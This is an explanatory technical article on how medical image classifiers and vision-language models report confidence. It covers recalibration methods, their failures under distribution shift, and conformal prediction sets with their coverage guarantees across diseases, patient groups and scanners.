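In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested these corrections on six network designs. They classed ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA as current, and ResNet, the Vision Transformer and the Swin Transformer as traditional. ConvNeXt and ResNet use convolutions, and the other four are transformers. The researchers fitted each correction on a tenth of ImageNet's validation images and tested it on the rest. They computed the ECE using 15 bins with equal numbers of images.

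On these familiar photographs, ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094, or 9.4 percentage points. The Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but its ECE was only 0.038. The three current networks tended to be underconfident. If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 77%.

Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021, although ConvNeXt's had been higher before scaling. It had little effect on the Swin Transformer. Isotonic regression and spline calibration did better than temperature scaling on all six networks. A more elaborate version of temperature scaling, which mixes the rescaled scores with the original ones and with equal scores for all classes, added little for the current networks.

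These results conflict with Minderer and colleagues' finding that accuracy and calibration had improved together. Hekler and colleagues did not test why, but they list network architecture, pretraining scale and newer training techniques as possible causes, all of which had changed at once. Some training techniques directly counteract the growth of logits described earlier. Label smoothing, for example, lowers the training target for the labelled class from 1 to slightly less, so very large logits no longer reduce the loss.

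Hekler and colleagues suggest that underconfidence may be the preferable error in medicine, where caution has value. However, if the top class's probability is nine points too low, the probabilities of the other classes are together nine points too high, and some may cross the threshold for a test the patient does not need. A hospital that sends low-confidence images to a physician would also send more than necessary.

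### When the images change

The same six networks were tested on 97 variants of ImageNet. Ninety-five of these contain photographs corrupted in one of 19 ways, such as fog, motion blur or JPEG compression, at one of five levels of severity. The other two contain unaltered photographs. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 new pictures collected by ImageNet's original procedure, and ImageNet-A has 7,500 that researchers selected because a ResNet-50 tended to misclassify them.

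The ECE of the traditional networks rose as the damage to the images grew more severe, while the ECE of the current networks fell even though they became less accurate. On ImageNet-V2, the current networks' ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on the original photographs, and the traditional networks' ECE was 0.016 to 0.051 higher.

Under distribution shift, accuracy usually falls faster than confidence, so a network that starts out underconfident becomes better calibrated before it becomes overconfident. Consider a hypothetical network whose confidence falls from 0.77 on clean images to 0.66 on blurred ones, while its accuracy falls from 0.86 to 0.65. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 0.09 to 0.01. If a developer uses temperature scaling to raise the network's confidence on clean images to 0.86, the same temperature might raise its confidence on blurred images to 0.76, which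 would widen the gap there to 0.11.

EVA showed this effect. Compared with no correction, temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5. Every other correction in the study also worsened EVA's calibration at those two levels. Recalibration raised its ECE even on ImageNet-V2, a moderate shift. ConvNeXt benefited from recalibration on ImageNet-V2 but not on ImageNet-A. ResNet and the Vision Transformer, which had no underconfidence to offset the effect of the shift, benefited on both collections, though less on ImageNet-A.

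This harm is measured against each network's own uncorrected scores. After recalibration, the current networks still had a lower ECE than the traditional ones, even under severe shift. The advantage of the flexible corrections shrank as severity increased, and on the Vision Transformer at severity 5, temperature scaling beat both isotonic regression and splines.

Hekler and colleagues fitted every correction on undamaged photographs. A hospital that fits its correction on its own images is better placed, but faces the same risk when it buys a new scanner or starts seeing different patients.

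### Four medical datasets

Hekler and colleagues then adapted four of the designs (ResNet, ConvNeXt, the Vision Transformer and BEiT) to medical images. They started from networks trained on ImageNet, replaced the final layer and retrained in two stages. The four datasets were:

| Images | Number | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | Benign or malignant |
| Dermatoscope images of skin | 10,015 | Seven types of pigmented lesion |
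| Retinal scans (optical coherence tomography) | 109,309 | Four classes of retinal condition |
| Chest X-rays of children | 5,586 | Pneumonia or not |

The two convolutional designs were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four tasks. The researchers suggest that convolutions suit standardised images in which the signs of disease are small and local. They tested only four designs with one training procedure, which isn't enough to confirm that explanation, and Tao and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two kinds of design in their skin experiments.

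Recalibration helped about as much on the skin images as on everyday photographs, but less on the ultrasound images, retinal scans and chest X-rays. Temperature scaling and its mixed version were the most reliable methods across the four datasets, whereas isotonic regression and splines had performed best on ImageNet. Small samples may explain part of this, since a collection of 780 images leaves few for fitting a curve.

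The errors also stopped cancelling out. When Hekler and colleagues damaged the skin images in 15 ways, some of them specific to dermatology, such as black corners or stray characters, the ECE now rose with the error rate for every design, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. ConvNeXt had the lowest ECE throughout. The researchers conclude that the current networks' resilience on ImageNet came from extensive pretraining on similar photographs, not from their design. They recommend ConvNeXt with temperature scaling for practical use.

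### The direction has to be measured locally

A hospital therefore cannot infer from ConvNeXt's underconfidence on ImageNet how a ConvNeXt-based product will err on the hospital's own skin images. Cervical screening provides a medical case of underconfidence. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, trained two small transformers to sort 917 images of single cells into normal and abnormal. The fitted temperatures averaged 0.655 for Swin-Tiny and 0.587 for TinyViT-5M, both below 1, so both networks had been underconfident. Temperature scaling reduced Swin-Tiny's ECE from 0.053 to 0.025 and TinyViT's from 0.059 to 0.030.

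Their training recipe, which included label smoothing of 0.1, probably contributed, although they did not test this. With two classes, label smoothing of 0.1 in its usual form sets a target of 0.95 for the labelled class, while the networks were right on more than 96% of the test images. Swin-Tiny also responded well to temperature scaling, whereas the larger Swin Transformer in Hekler and colleagues' study did not, so a design's name is a poor guide even to whether temperature scaling will work. In an earlier study of a different cervical test, liquid-based cytology, Albzour and Lam found that temperature scaling reduced the ECE by 85 to 95%.

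Recalibration can also fail if the held-out images used to fit it are poorly chosen. In *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 to recognise nine types of tissue in small patches of colon slides. They fitted its temperature on patches from the same slides as the training patches, where the network was 99.7% accurate and had an ECE of 0.003, so there was almost no calibration error to correct. On patches from other patients, accuracy was 91.1%, and the fitted temperature lowered the ECE only from 0.058 to 0.054.

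A hospital can check whether a model is over- or underconfident by comparing its average confidence with its accuracy on the hospital's own labelled cases. With 200 cases and an accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy typically varies by about three percentage points by chance. The check would therefore probably reveal an error of nine points, like ConvNeXt's, but not an error of two. It also misses errors that cancel out because the model is overconfident for some groups of patients and underconfident for others.

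### Correct percentages and correct ranking

A hospital that sends uncertain images to a specialist needs the network's confidence to be higher on images it classifies correctly than on those it gets wrong. Researchers often measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means confidence separates correct from wrong answers no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

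Ranking and calibration are independent. The perfectly calibrated network described earlier, which reports 0.78 for every image, has an AUROC of 0.5. Another network might give 0.99 to every image it gets right and 0.95 to every image it gets wrong. Its percentages are badly misleading, but its AUROC is 1. Isotonic regression could repair the second network's percentages almost completely, because its scores already separate right answers from wrong ones. The first network gives every image the same score, so no correction that preserves the order can raise its AUROC.

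Albzour and Lam's results show that selecting predictions by confidence can work better even when calibration is worse. Besides the single networks, they tested an ensemble that averages the scores of both. They kept only the most confident share of the test images and recorded the error rate among those images as the share grew. Averaged over all shares, the error rate was 0.0022 for the ensemble and 0.0045 for Swin-Tiny, and the ensemble's was lower in all five rounds of testing. However, the ensemble's ECE after recalibration was higher, at 0.034 against 0.025. Averaging two networks makes confidence less extreme, which worsens the underconfidence of these scores, but it also lowers confidence in mistakes that only one of the networks makes.

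In the combined test results, the ensemble made no errors on the 72.8% of images it was most confident about. Swin-Tiny made its first error after 18.3%. These figures exaggerate the difference between the models, because each depends on a single confident mistake. The ensemble also missed 14 abnormal cells, while Swin-Tiny missed 10, and in screening a missed abnormality is more serious than a false alarm. Three quarters of the images in the collection show abnormal cells, whereas most slides in a real screening programme are normal.

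### Confidence written as text

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and generates its answer one word or word fragment at a time. If a user asks for a percentage, the model generates that as text too. It writes "95" because those digits are a likely continuation, and it need not compute a score for each diagnosis to do so. Microsoft gives this lack of a probability as a reason for adding separate classification layers to its CARE-X model, and says these layers produce a calibrated score alongside the written answer.

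Sinhal and colleagues tested what such a number is worth. They gave patches of colon tissue to MedGemma, an open medical model with 27 billion adjustable weights, and to Gemma 3, the general model from which its developers built it. The prompt listed nine tissue types and asked for one label, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a sentence of reasoning. Neither model had any training on the task. On the 10,004 patches of the main collection, the results were:

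| | MedGemma | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40.6% | 35.5% |
| ECE (on about 2,000 of the patches) | 0.553 | 0.535 |
| Different confidence values used | 4 | 9 |
| AUROC | 0.499 | 0.698 |
| Accuracy on the rest after referring the least confident 15% | 40.7% | 40.4% |

The two models have equally poor ECE, but only Gemma 3's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. MedGemma gave the same value, evidently 95, for 96% of the patches. Ranking patches by how often MedGemma is right when it names that tissue type worked far better than ranking them by its stated confidence.

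Temperature scaling failed on these confidences. Since each answer comes with only one percentage, Sinhal and colleagues divided its log-odds by the temperature. A confidence of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94. A temperature of 2 lowers the confidence to 0.81, a temperature of 10 to 0.57, and a temperature of 200 to 0.504. No temperature lowers it below 0.5, but MedGemma was right on only about 40% of the patches, so a higher temperature always fitted better. The search stopped at 200, the highest value allowed. The ECE fell to 0.106, roughly the distance between 0.5 and the model's accuracy.

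Platt scaling can move confidence across 0.5, and it reduced the ECE to 0.010 by giving nearly every patch a confidence of about 0.41. Sinhal and colleagues computed a Brier score of 0.240 for whether each answer was right, the same score as assigning the average accuracy to every patch. A hospital that looked only at the ECE would conclude that the correction had succeeded, although the corrected confidence still gives no reason to refer one patch rather than another. Isotonic regression did improve Gemma 3's Brier score beyond that of a constant, from 0.230 to 0.200.

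The failure was specific to MedGemma with one prompt, which Sinhal and colleagues had chosen for the quality of its labels without looking at the confidence. With a restructured prompt, MedGemma's stated confidence became about as useful for referral as Gemma 3's. Asking the same question with five different prompts and counting how often the answers agreed also helped find errors. However, agreement does not prove that a model has used the image. Sinhal and colleagues cite a study in which a medical model gave consistent answers to reworded questions while barely relying on the picture.

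### Whether larger models or other signals help

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general-purpose models from three families, with 2 to 38 billion weights, on questions about medical images. Each model answered each question 20 times, and the agreement among its answers was used as its confidence. By this measure, every model was overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points. In the Qwen3-VL family, accuracy rose from 56% for the smallest model to 65% for the largest, but confidence rose from 86% to 95%, so the gap stayed at about 30 points. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to state their confidence in other ways, gave no consistent improvement.

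Recalibration worked much better than rewording the prompt. Platt scaling reduced the ECE of the mid-sized models' stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on questions with fixed answers such as yes or no, and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open questions. Part of this gain depends on how the error is measured, since an error of about 0.10 remained in both cases when each bin held the same number of answers.

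Platt scaling did not change the AUROC, which for InternVL3-8B, one of the mid-sized models, was 0.522 on fixed-answer questions both before and after scaling. To improve the ranking, Byun and colleagues combined the stated confidence with a signal from methods that alter the image and compare the model's outputs for the original and altered versions. They reasoned that an answer that does not depend on the image is less likely to be right. Adding this signal raised the AUROC on open questions by an average of 10.1 points.

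Another possible signal is the probability a model assigns to the words of its own answer. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) asked two small models to identify dishes in photographs. One of them, Qwen2-VL-2B, stated an average confidence between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. On clean photographs, its word probabilities had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.49 for its stated confidence. These values are rough because there were only 100 photographs per condition and very few errors. The signal is also not reliable in general, since Sinhal and colleagues did not get a dependable ranking from MedGemma's word probabilities.

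Recalibration also made calibration worse under severe shift on Ferdous's photographs, as Hekler and colleagues found in their work. Qwen2-VL was right on 99% of clean photographs, so its stated confidence of 0.90 was too low, and the fitted temperature of 0.50 raised it to 0.99. On very dark photographs, accuracy fell to 22% but stated confidence barely changed, so the same correction increased the ECE from 0.650 to 0.756.

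Further training can change how a model ranks its answers by confidence, as well as the percentages it states. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) compares several ways of training medical models to state their confidence. On one set of medical image questions, RLCR reduced the ECE of a two-billion-weight model from 0.539 to 0.150, which is still large for clinical use, and raised its AUROC from 0.579 to 0.822. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) applies a similar idea to written reports, with a confidence score for the whole report or for each sentence. The measure of correctness there can be similarity to a radiologist's reference report, so a score of 0.80 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance that a diagnosis is right.

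### A test that penalises confident mistakes

Most tests of medical chatbots count only correct answers, which rewards guessing. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) began as such a test, with 50 deliberately difficult cases that separate novice from expert radiologists. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported that radiologists got 83% right and trainees 45%. GPT-5 had reached 30%, and the newer Gemini 3.0 Pro reached 51%.

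In the second version, RadLE 2.0, respondents rate their confidence from 0 to 4 and can answer "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a correct answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The Ashoka University laboratory behind the test ran 16 models on 200 cases. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

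Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of the 16 models, and its accuracy was close to that of the radiologists, but it did not have the highest score. Open-weight models and models trained for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. The laboratory says that several models would have scored much better if they had declined more often. It has not yet published its full scientific paper, and because the cases are unusually hard, the results do not measure error rates in everyday radiology.

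The points also don't measure calibration. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains at every confidence level, a model that is 55% sure gets the highest expected score by claiming the highest level, and it should answer "I don't know" only when it is less than 50% sure. Under the Brier score, the same model gets its best expected score by reporting 0.55. A high RadLE 2.0 score therefore shows that a model is often right when it answers, but not whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

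## How a prediction set is built and what its guarantee covers

Recalibration is meant to correct the percentages, but it can fail when the images change. Conformal prediction instead uses the unaltered percentages to build a set of classes. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their research group developed the approach in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025). Split conformal prediction, the common version for image classifiers, needs a trained network and a *calibration set* of labelled images not used in training.

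### Setting the threshold

The method gives every candidate class for an image a *nonconformity score*, which is high when the class fits the image poorly. The simplest choice is one minus the class score. For $n$ calibration images and an error rate $\alpha$, the procedure has three steps:

1. Compute the nonconformity score of the true class for each calibration image.
2. Sort these $n$ scores from smallest to largest, and take the one in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up.
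3. For a new image, compute the nonconformity score of every class and keep each class whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration images and an error rate of 0.10, $k$ is $100 \times 0.90 = 90$, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.89, the set for a new image contains every class with a class score of at least 0.11. For the chest X-ray in the opening example, the set includes effusion (0.52), infiltrate (0.27) and atelectasis (0.12), and excludes pneumonia (0.06) and "no finding" (0.03). Atelectasis is only 0.01 above the cutoff, so a slight change to the image could remove it.

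A lower error rate requires more calibration images. For 99% coverage, the method needs at least 99 images, and with exactly 99 the threshold is the largest of their scores. With 98 images, the threshold would have to be the 99th smallest of 98 scores, which doesn't exist. The method then sets the threshold to infinity and returns every class for every patient.

### Why poor class scores do not lower average coverage

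Suppose the new X-ray's true class were known, and someone placed its nonconformity score among the 99 calibration scores. It would have some rank from 1 to 100. The method assumes that the calibration images and the new image are *exchangeable*, which means that putting them in a different order would not change their joint distribution. Every rank is then equally likely. The new score has a 90 in 100 chance of being among the 90 smallest, and whenever it is, it lies at or below the threshold and the set contains the true class. In general, for a new image $X$ with true class $Y$ and prediction set $C(X)$,

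$$P(Y \in C(X)) \ge \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

If no two scores are equal, coverage also exceeds the target by at most $1/(n+1)$.

This argument uses only the order of the scores. It does not assume that a class score of 0.52 corresponds to a frequency of 52%, so it holds even for a badly calibrated network. Bellotti and Zhao note that coverage holds for any choice of nonconformity score, and that a poor choice only makes the sets larger. If a network assigned scores to five classes at random, its sets would have to contain 4.5 classes on average to include the true one 90% of the time. Overconfidence also enlarges the sets, but by less. If an overconfident network gives the true class a score of 0.02 or less on more than a tenth of the calibration images, the threshold rises to about 0.98, and the sets include every class that scores at least 0.02.

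Hullman and colleagues point out that the training images do not have to resemble the calibration images. A hospital can therefore buy a network trained in another country and set the threshold on its own patients. But the guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets, and the hospital has only one. With a 90% target, the hospital's actual coverage typically differs from the target by about three percentage points if it calibrates on 99 images, and by about one point if it calibrates on 1,000.

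### Three ways to score a class

When one minus the class score is used as the nonconformity score, every image has the same cut-off, so the hardest images can get an empty prediction set. For example, if the cut-off is 0.11 and a network spreads its scores evenly over 12 classes, each class scores 0.083 and none is included.

*Adaptive prediction sets* (APS), which Romano, Sesia and Candès introduced in 2020, add up class scores instead. Let $p_{(1)} \ge p_{(2)} \ge \dots$ be the class scores sorted from highest to lowest, and let $r$ be the rank of class $y$. Its nonconformity score is

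$$s(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{r-1} p_{(j)} + u\,p_{(r)},$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn afresh for each image. The formula imitates an ideal case. If the class scores were the true probabilities, a set built by adding classes from the top until their total reached 90% would cover every kind of image at least 90% of the time. Easy images would get short lists and hard images long ones.

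The random term corrects for excess coverage. Suppose effusion has a class score of 0.97, which is also its true probability. A set with effusion alone then contains the true class for 97% of such images. With a threshold of 0.90, the random term leaves effusion out whenever $u$ exceeds 0.93. About 7% of these images then get an empty set, and coverage falls to 90%. However, the same image can get different sets on two runs. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) avoids this by fixing $u$ at 0. The top class then always has a nonconformity score of zero, so it is always in the set.

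APS sets can become very long when there are hundreds of classes, because many tiny class scores add up slowly. *Regularised adaptive prediction sets* (RAPS), which Angelopoulos, Bates, Malik and Jordan introduced in 2021, add a penalty for low-ranked classes:

$$s_{\text{RAPS}}(x,y) = s(x,y) + \lambda \max(0,\, r - k_0).$$

The user chooses the size of the penalty, $\lambda$, and the rank $k_0$ after which it starts. For the example X-ray, with $\lambda = 0.05$ and $k_0 = 2$, the nonconformity scores are:

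| Class | Class score | One minus class score | APS, $u = 1$ | APS, $u = 0.5$ | RAPS, $u = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Infiltrate | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Atelectasis | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Pneumonia | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.07 |
| No finding | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.15 |

The threshold of 0.89 applies only to the third column. APS and RAPS each need their own threshold, which the developer finds by scoring the calibration images with that method's formula.

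### What recalibration does to the sets

Temperature scaling can change prediction sets when there are more than two classes, though it has no effect with two classes and the simplest score. It never changes the order of classes within one image, but with more classes it can change which of two images has the higher score for a class, as shown earlier, and the same threshold applies to all images. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) gives this explanation for its finding that temperature scaling made sets smaller. The paper used a close relative of conformal prediction that applies a cut-off directly to the class scores.

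For adaptive methods such as APS, the effect seems to go the other way. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (Dabah and Tirer, 2024) found in extensive experiments that temperature scaling enlarged these methods' sets but improved coverage for individual classes. *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* (2024) offers a theoretical reason, which is that a lower temperature reduces the average set size for APS without the random term. Correcting an overconfident network requires a temperature above 1, which spreads probability over the lower-ranked classes, so more of them are needed to reach a given total. By the same reasoning, correcting an underconfident network such as ConvNeXt should make its APS sets smaller.

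A network with a lower ECE does not necessarily have smaller sets either. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness*, Hu, Tripodi and colleagues (2026) tested five types of model that predict features of a tumour from tissue slides, gene activity or both. They argue that better calibration leads directly to smaller sets, but their figures are mixed. On one breast cancer task, two models had ECEs of 0.058 and 0.144 but the same average set size of 1.97 classes. On another, two models had almost the same ECE, about 0.125, but the more accurate one (64.6% against 59.3%) had smaller sets, with an average of 1.99 classes against 2.34. Accuracy therefore seems to affect set size at least as much as calibration does.

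### An average over patients

Researchers call the guaranteed average *marginal coverage*. A clinician would prefer *conditional coverage*, which would hold for every image $x$ separately:

$$P(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

No method can guarantee coverage for each individual image in a useful form without further assumptions about the data. Almost every X-ray is unique, so the calibration set contains no group of identical images to check this on. Kaur and colleagues describe how average coverage can mislead. If 90% of cases are straightforward and 10% are difficult, a method can reach 90% coverage by including the true class in the prediction set for every straightforward case and for none of the difficult ones.

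Misses are concentrated in images that the network gets wrong with high confidence. Suppose it gives 0.97 to effusion when the patient has pneumonia. The other four classes share the remaining 0.03, so none of them can reach the cut-off of 0.11. The set contains only effusion, which will mislead a clinician who takes a small set as a sign of an easy image. On four large collections of everyday images, Kaur and colleagues found that when the top class was wrong, coverage fell as the network's confidence rose, even after temperature scaling.

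Their remedy is to vary the threshold from image to image, based on the network's confidence and a "trust score", which compares the image's distance from training images of the predicted class with its distance from training images of any other class. To measure the benefit, they grouped the ImageNet test images by confidence and by the rank of the true class, and averaged how far each group's coverage was from 90%. The new method reduced this average gap from 33.1 to 23.7 percentage points, but the average set grew from 4.3 classes to 22.4. On Places365-LT, a scene dataset with some rare classes, the gap fell from 13.2 to 11.8 points and the sets became smaller. The method therefore only partly solves the problem, and its effect on set size depends heavily on the data.

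### Coverage for each disease

High coverage of a common class can offset low coverage of rarer ones in the overall rate. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with skin lesions, 800 have harmless moles and 200 have other conditions. If the prediction sets contain the true class for 95% of the moles and 70% of the other lesions, they cover 760 plus 140 patients, or 90% of the group.

In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) observed this pattern in real images. They trained five networks to recognise seven skin conditions and set APS thresholds on 500 calibration images. Overall coverage was close to the target, but it was above the target for moles and below it for the six other conditions, including melanoma. A clinic needs the opposite, since missing a melanoma does far more harm than missing a mole.

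Differences between classes can also be small. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, built prediction sets for the grade of prostate cancer in biopsies, on a scale from 1 to 5. With a coverage target of 80%, and counting empty sets as misses, the results were:

| Cancer grade | Biopsies | Sets containing the true grade | Coverage |
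|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 172 | 141 | 82% |
| 2 | 62 | 44 | 71% |
| 3 | 31 | 25 | 81% |
| 4 | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| 5 | 48 | 42 | 88% |
| All | 354 | 285 | 81% |

Only grade 2 falls clearly below the target, and with 62 biopsies a shortfall of nine points could still be due to chance.

The usual remedy is a separate threshold for each class. To decide whether melanoma belongs in a set, the method compares its nonconformity score with a threshold calculated from melanoma calibration images alone. The rank argument then applies within each class, so the guarantee holds for each disease separately. Separate thresholds also let a hospital choose a different error rate for each disease. When Olsson and colleagues raised the confidence level for grade 1 from 67% to 85%, the number of grade 1 biopsies with a wrong set fell from 49 to 20, but the number with more than one grade in the set rose from 4 to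 33.

Setting a separate threshold for each class requires many more labelled images. A 90% guarantee needs at least nine calibration images per class, and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99. Fitzpatrick 17k, a public collection of 16,577 skin photographs, covers 114 conditions. A 99% guarantee for each condition would need at least 11,286 calibration images, about two thirds of the collection, even if the conditions were equally common. The minimum is also too small for reliable results, since with nine images the coverage for a disease would typically differ from 90% by about nine points. Mehrtens and colleagues ask whether a hospital with enough labelled images for separate thresholds should use them to improve the classifier instead.

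Unequal coverage also makes average coverage depend on how common each disease is. If the invented clinic instead saw 400 patients with moles and 600 with other conditions, coverage would fall from 90% to 80% with the same network and threshold. Mehrtens and colleagues produced this kind of failure by resampling tissue images to change the share of each class. A hospital that knows its disease frequencies can weight the calibration images to match them. However, if it has only ten calibration images of a disease common in its clinic, those ten will largely determine the threshold.

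### Coverage for groups of patients

A threshold set on all patients can also give coverage below the target for a minority of them. Kaur and colleagues measured coverage by skin type on Fitzpatrick 17k, which grades skin from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). Coverage was 90% overall but 86% for the skin type with the lowest coverage. Setting a separate threshold for each skin type left the lowest figure at 86%. Their method, which does not use skin type, raised it to 87%. Part of the remaining gap may be chance, because the lowest of several measured values tends to fall below the target even when every group's true coverage is 90%. All three methods produced long lists, averaging 27 to 30 of the 114 conditions.

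Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, tried separate thresholds for each skin type on the same collection. With APS and a 90% target, their measure of the difference in coverage between skin types fell only from 0.026 to 0.024, while their measure of the difference in set size rose from 3.5 to 9.7. With a 50% target, the difference in coverage fell more, from 0.059 to 0.045. The lightest and darkest skin types got the largest sets. The researchers suggest that this is because malignant lesions are more common in patients with light skin in this collection, and because the darkest skin type makes up only about 4% of the images. They regard the larger sets as an accurate sign of greater uncertainty.

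But larger sets may be less helpful to the people who use them. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) reports experiments in which people made decisions with the help of prediction sets, and equalising coverage across groups made the outcomes less fair. The paper proposes that groups that are harder to classify need larger sets to reach the same coverage, and that larger sets put them at a disadvantage. Equal coverage therefore does not show that a system serves all patients equally well.

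Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025) report a more favourable result in *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*. They tested a Google model on the skin lesions of ISIC 2019 with a coverage target of 80%. For each condition, they counted how often the true class was among the two most probable members of the set. This happened in 80 to 100% of cases in all three age groups, for men and women. Coverage is at least that high, because any class among the top two is in the set, so the target appears to hold in these groups. However, the rarest condition has only 239 images in the whole collection, which leaves very few test images once they are divided by age and sex. On a collection from Asian patients, the range was about 70 to 90%, so it is unclear whether every condition reached the target. The paper also wrongly describes the guarantee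 as giving each patient an individual bound.

### Another scanner or hospital

Exchangeability fails when new images differ systematically from the calibration images. Olsson and colleagues isolated the effect of the scanner by training their system only on biopsy slides from one make of scanner and testing it on the same 449 slides scanned on both that make and another. The sets missed the true class no more often than allowed on the familiar scanner, but too often on the other at every error rate. The guarantee also failed on 330 slides from another laboratory in Sweden and on 1,220 from a hospital in Norway.

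Conformal prediction helped reveal the problem. A statistical test comparing predictions on the calibration slides and the new slides detected the difference after 49 slides from the new scanner, and after 10 and 12 slides from the two outside laboratories. A hospital could run such a test before relying on the prediction sets, but it would still have to correct the threshold.

New local calibration images can restore the guarantee. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in tissue images from three clinics and applied them to images from two others. Coverage fell below the target at the new clinics, and a new threshold set with 1,000 of their images raised it back to the target. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports a similar test on 2,000 blood cell images from an outside collection, with half used to reset the threshold and the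 rest used for testing. Coverage was 90.2% for a target of 90% and 94.6% for a target of 95%. The shortfall at the 95% target is well within chance variation for 1,000 images. At that target, 6.4% of the sets contained more than one cell type, compared with none on the original test images. The sets were larger because the network was less certain about the new images.

The new images also need correct labels, because the guarantee concerns the recorded label. Penso treats mislabelled calibration images as a separate threat to conformal prediction. Suppose a fifth of the labels are random mistakes. Most of these wrong labels get high nonconformity scores, so the threshold for 90% coverage falls among them, and the sets include far more classes than necessary. Systematic mistakes can instead make the sets too small. If some melanomas are labelled as moles and the network has learned the same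 mistake, the threshold will be too low and the sets will miss melanomas. Penso's correction estimates how often labels are wrong and uses that rate to work out what the scores would have been with correct labels.

A hospital without new labels can weight its old calibration images instead, giving more weight to those that resemble the new patients' images. This corrects for a different mix of images, but not for a change in which diagnosis goes with a given image. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of pancreatic tumours that used molecular data, weighting did not change coverage on patients from another collection, which was 84.7% for a target of 95%.

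### How much the sets help with few classes

Many medical tasks have only two to four possible answers, so a set that includes the true class may rule out very little. Mehrtens and colleagues give two ways to reach 90% coverage on a two-class task. In one, 80% of patients get a correct single answer, 10% get both classes and 10% get a wrong single answer. In the other, 90% get both classes and the remaining 10% get a single answer that is always wrong. Both satisfy the guarantee, so it does not ensure that single-class sets are accurate. For hospitals that want to act only on reliable single answers, Mehrtens and colleagues recommend a confidence cut-off designed to control the accuracy of those answers.

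In practice, prediction sets can still catch many errors. On 794 prostate biopsies from the laboratory and scanners used in training, the system of Olsson and colleagues made 14 mistakes when it had to choose between benign tissue and cancer. With conformal prediction at a confidence level of 99.9%, it made one mistake and marked 175 biopsies (22%) as uncertain, for a pathologist to review. The standard procedure would need at least 999 calibration images at that level, but the study lists 837, so the researchers evidently used a variant. The single mistake is therefore better read as a measured result than as proof of the guarantee. On 179 biopsies with unusual tissue, mistakes fell from 44 to 3, but the system marked 143 (80%) as uncertain.

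Hu and colleagues measured how often the set contained the true class when the model's top answer was wrong. Over four cancer tasks and all their models, this happened in 79.7% of misclassified cases. The coverage target was 90%, and the results by task were:

| Task | Classes | Accuracy | Coverage | Average set size | Misclassified cases with the true class in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
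| Breast: loss of DNA segments | 3 | 59.6% | 90.2% | 1.99 | 75.7% |
| Breast: cancer subtype | 4 | 64.1% | 90.2% | 2.00 | 72.6% |
| Lung: biopsy site | 3 | 45.6% | 93.1% | 2.55 | 87.3% |
| Lung: tumour site | 3 | 44.4% | 91.5% | 2.51 | 84.8% |

The last column can be calculated from accuracy and coverage. In the first row, the sets contain the true class in 90.2% of cases, and the top answer is right in 59.6%. The difference, 30.6% of cases, is where the top answer is wrong but the set contains the true class, which is about 76% of the 40.4% misclassified. At the same coverage, a less accurate model gets a higher figure, and the two lung tasks, with the lowest accuracy, have the highest figures.

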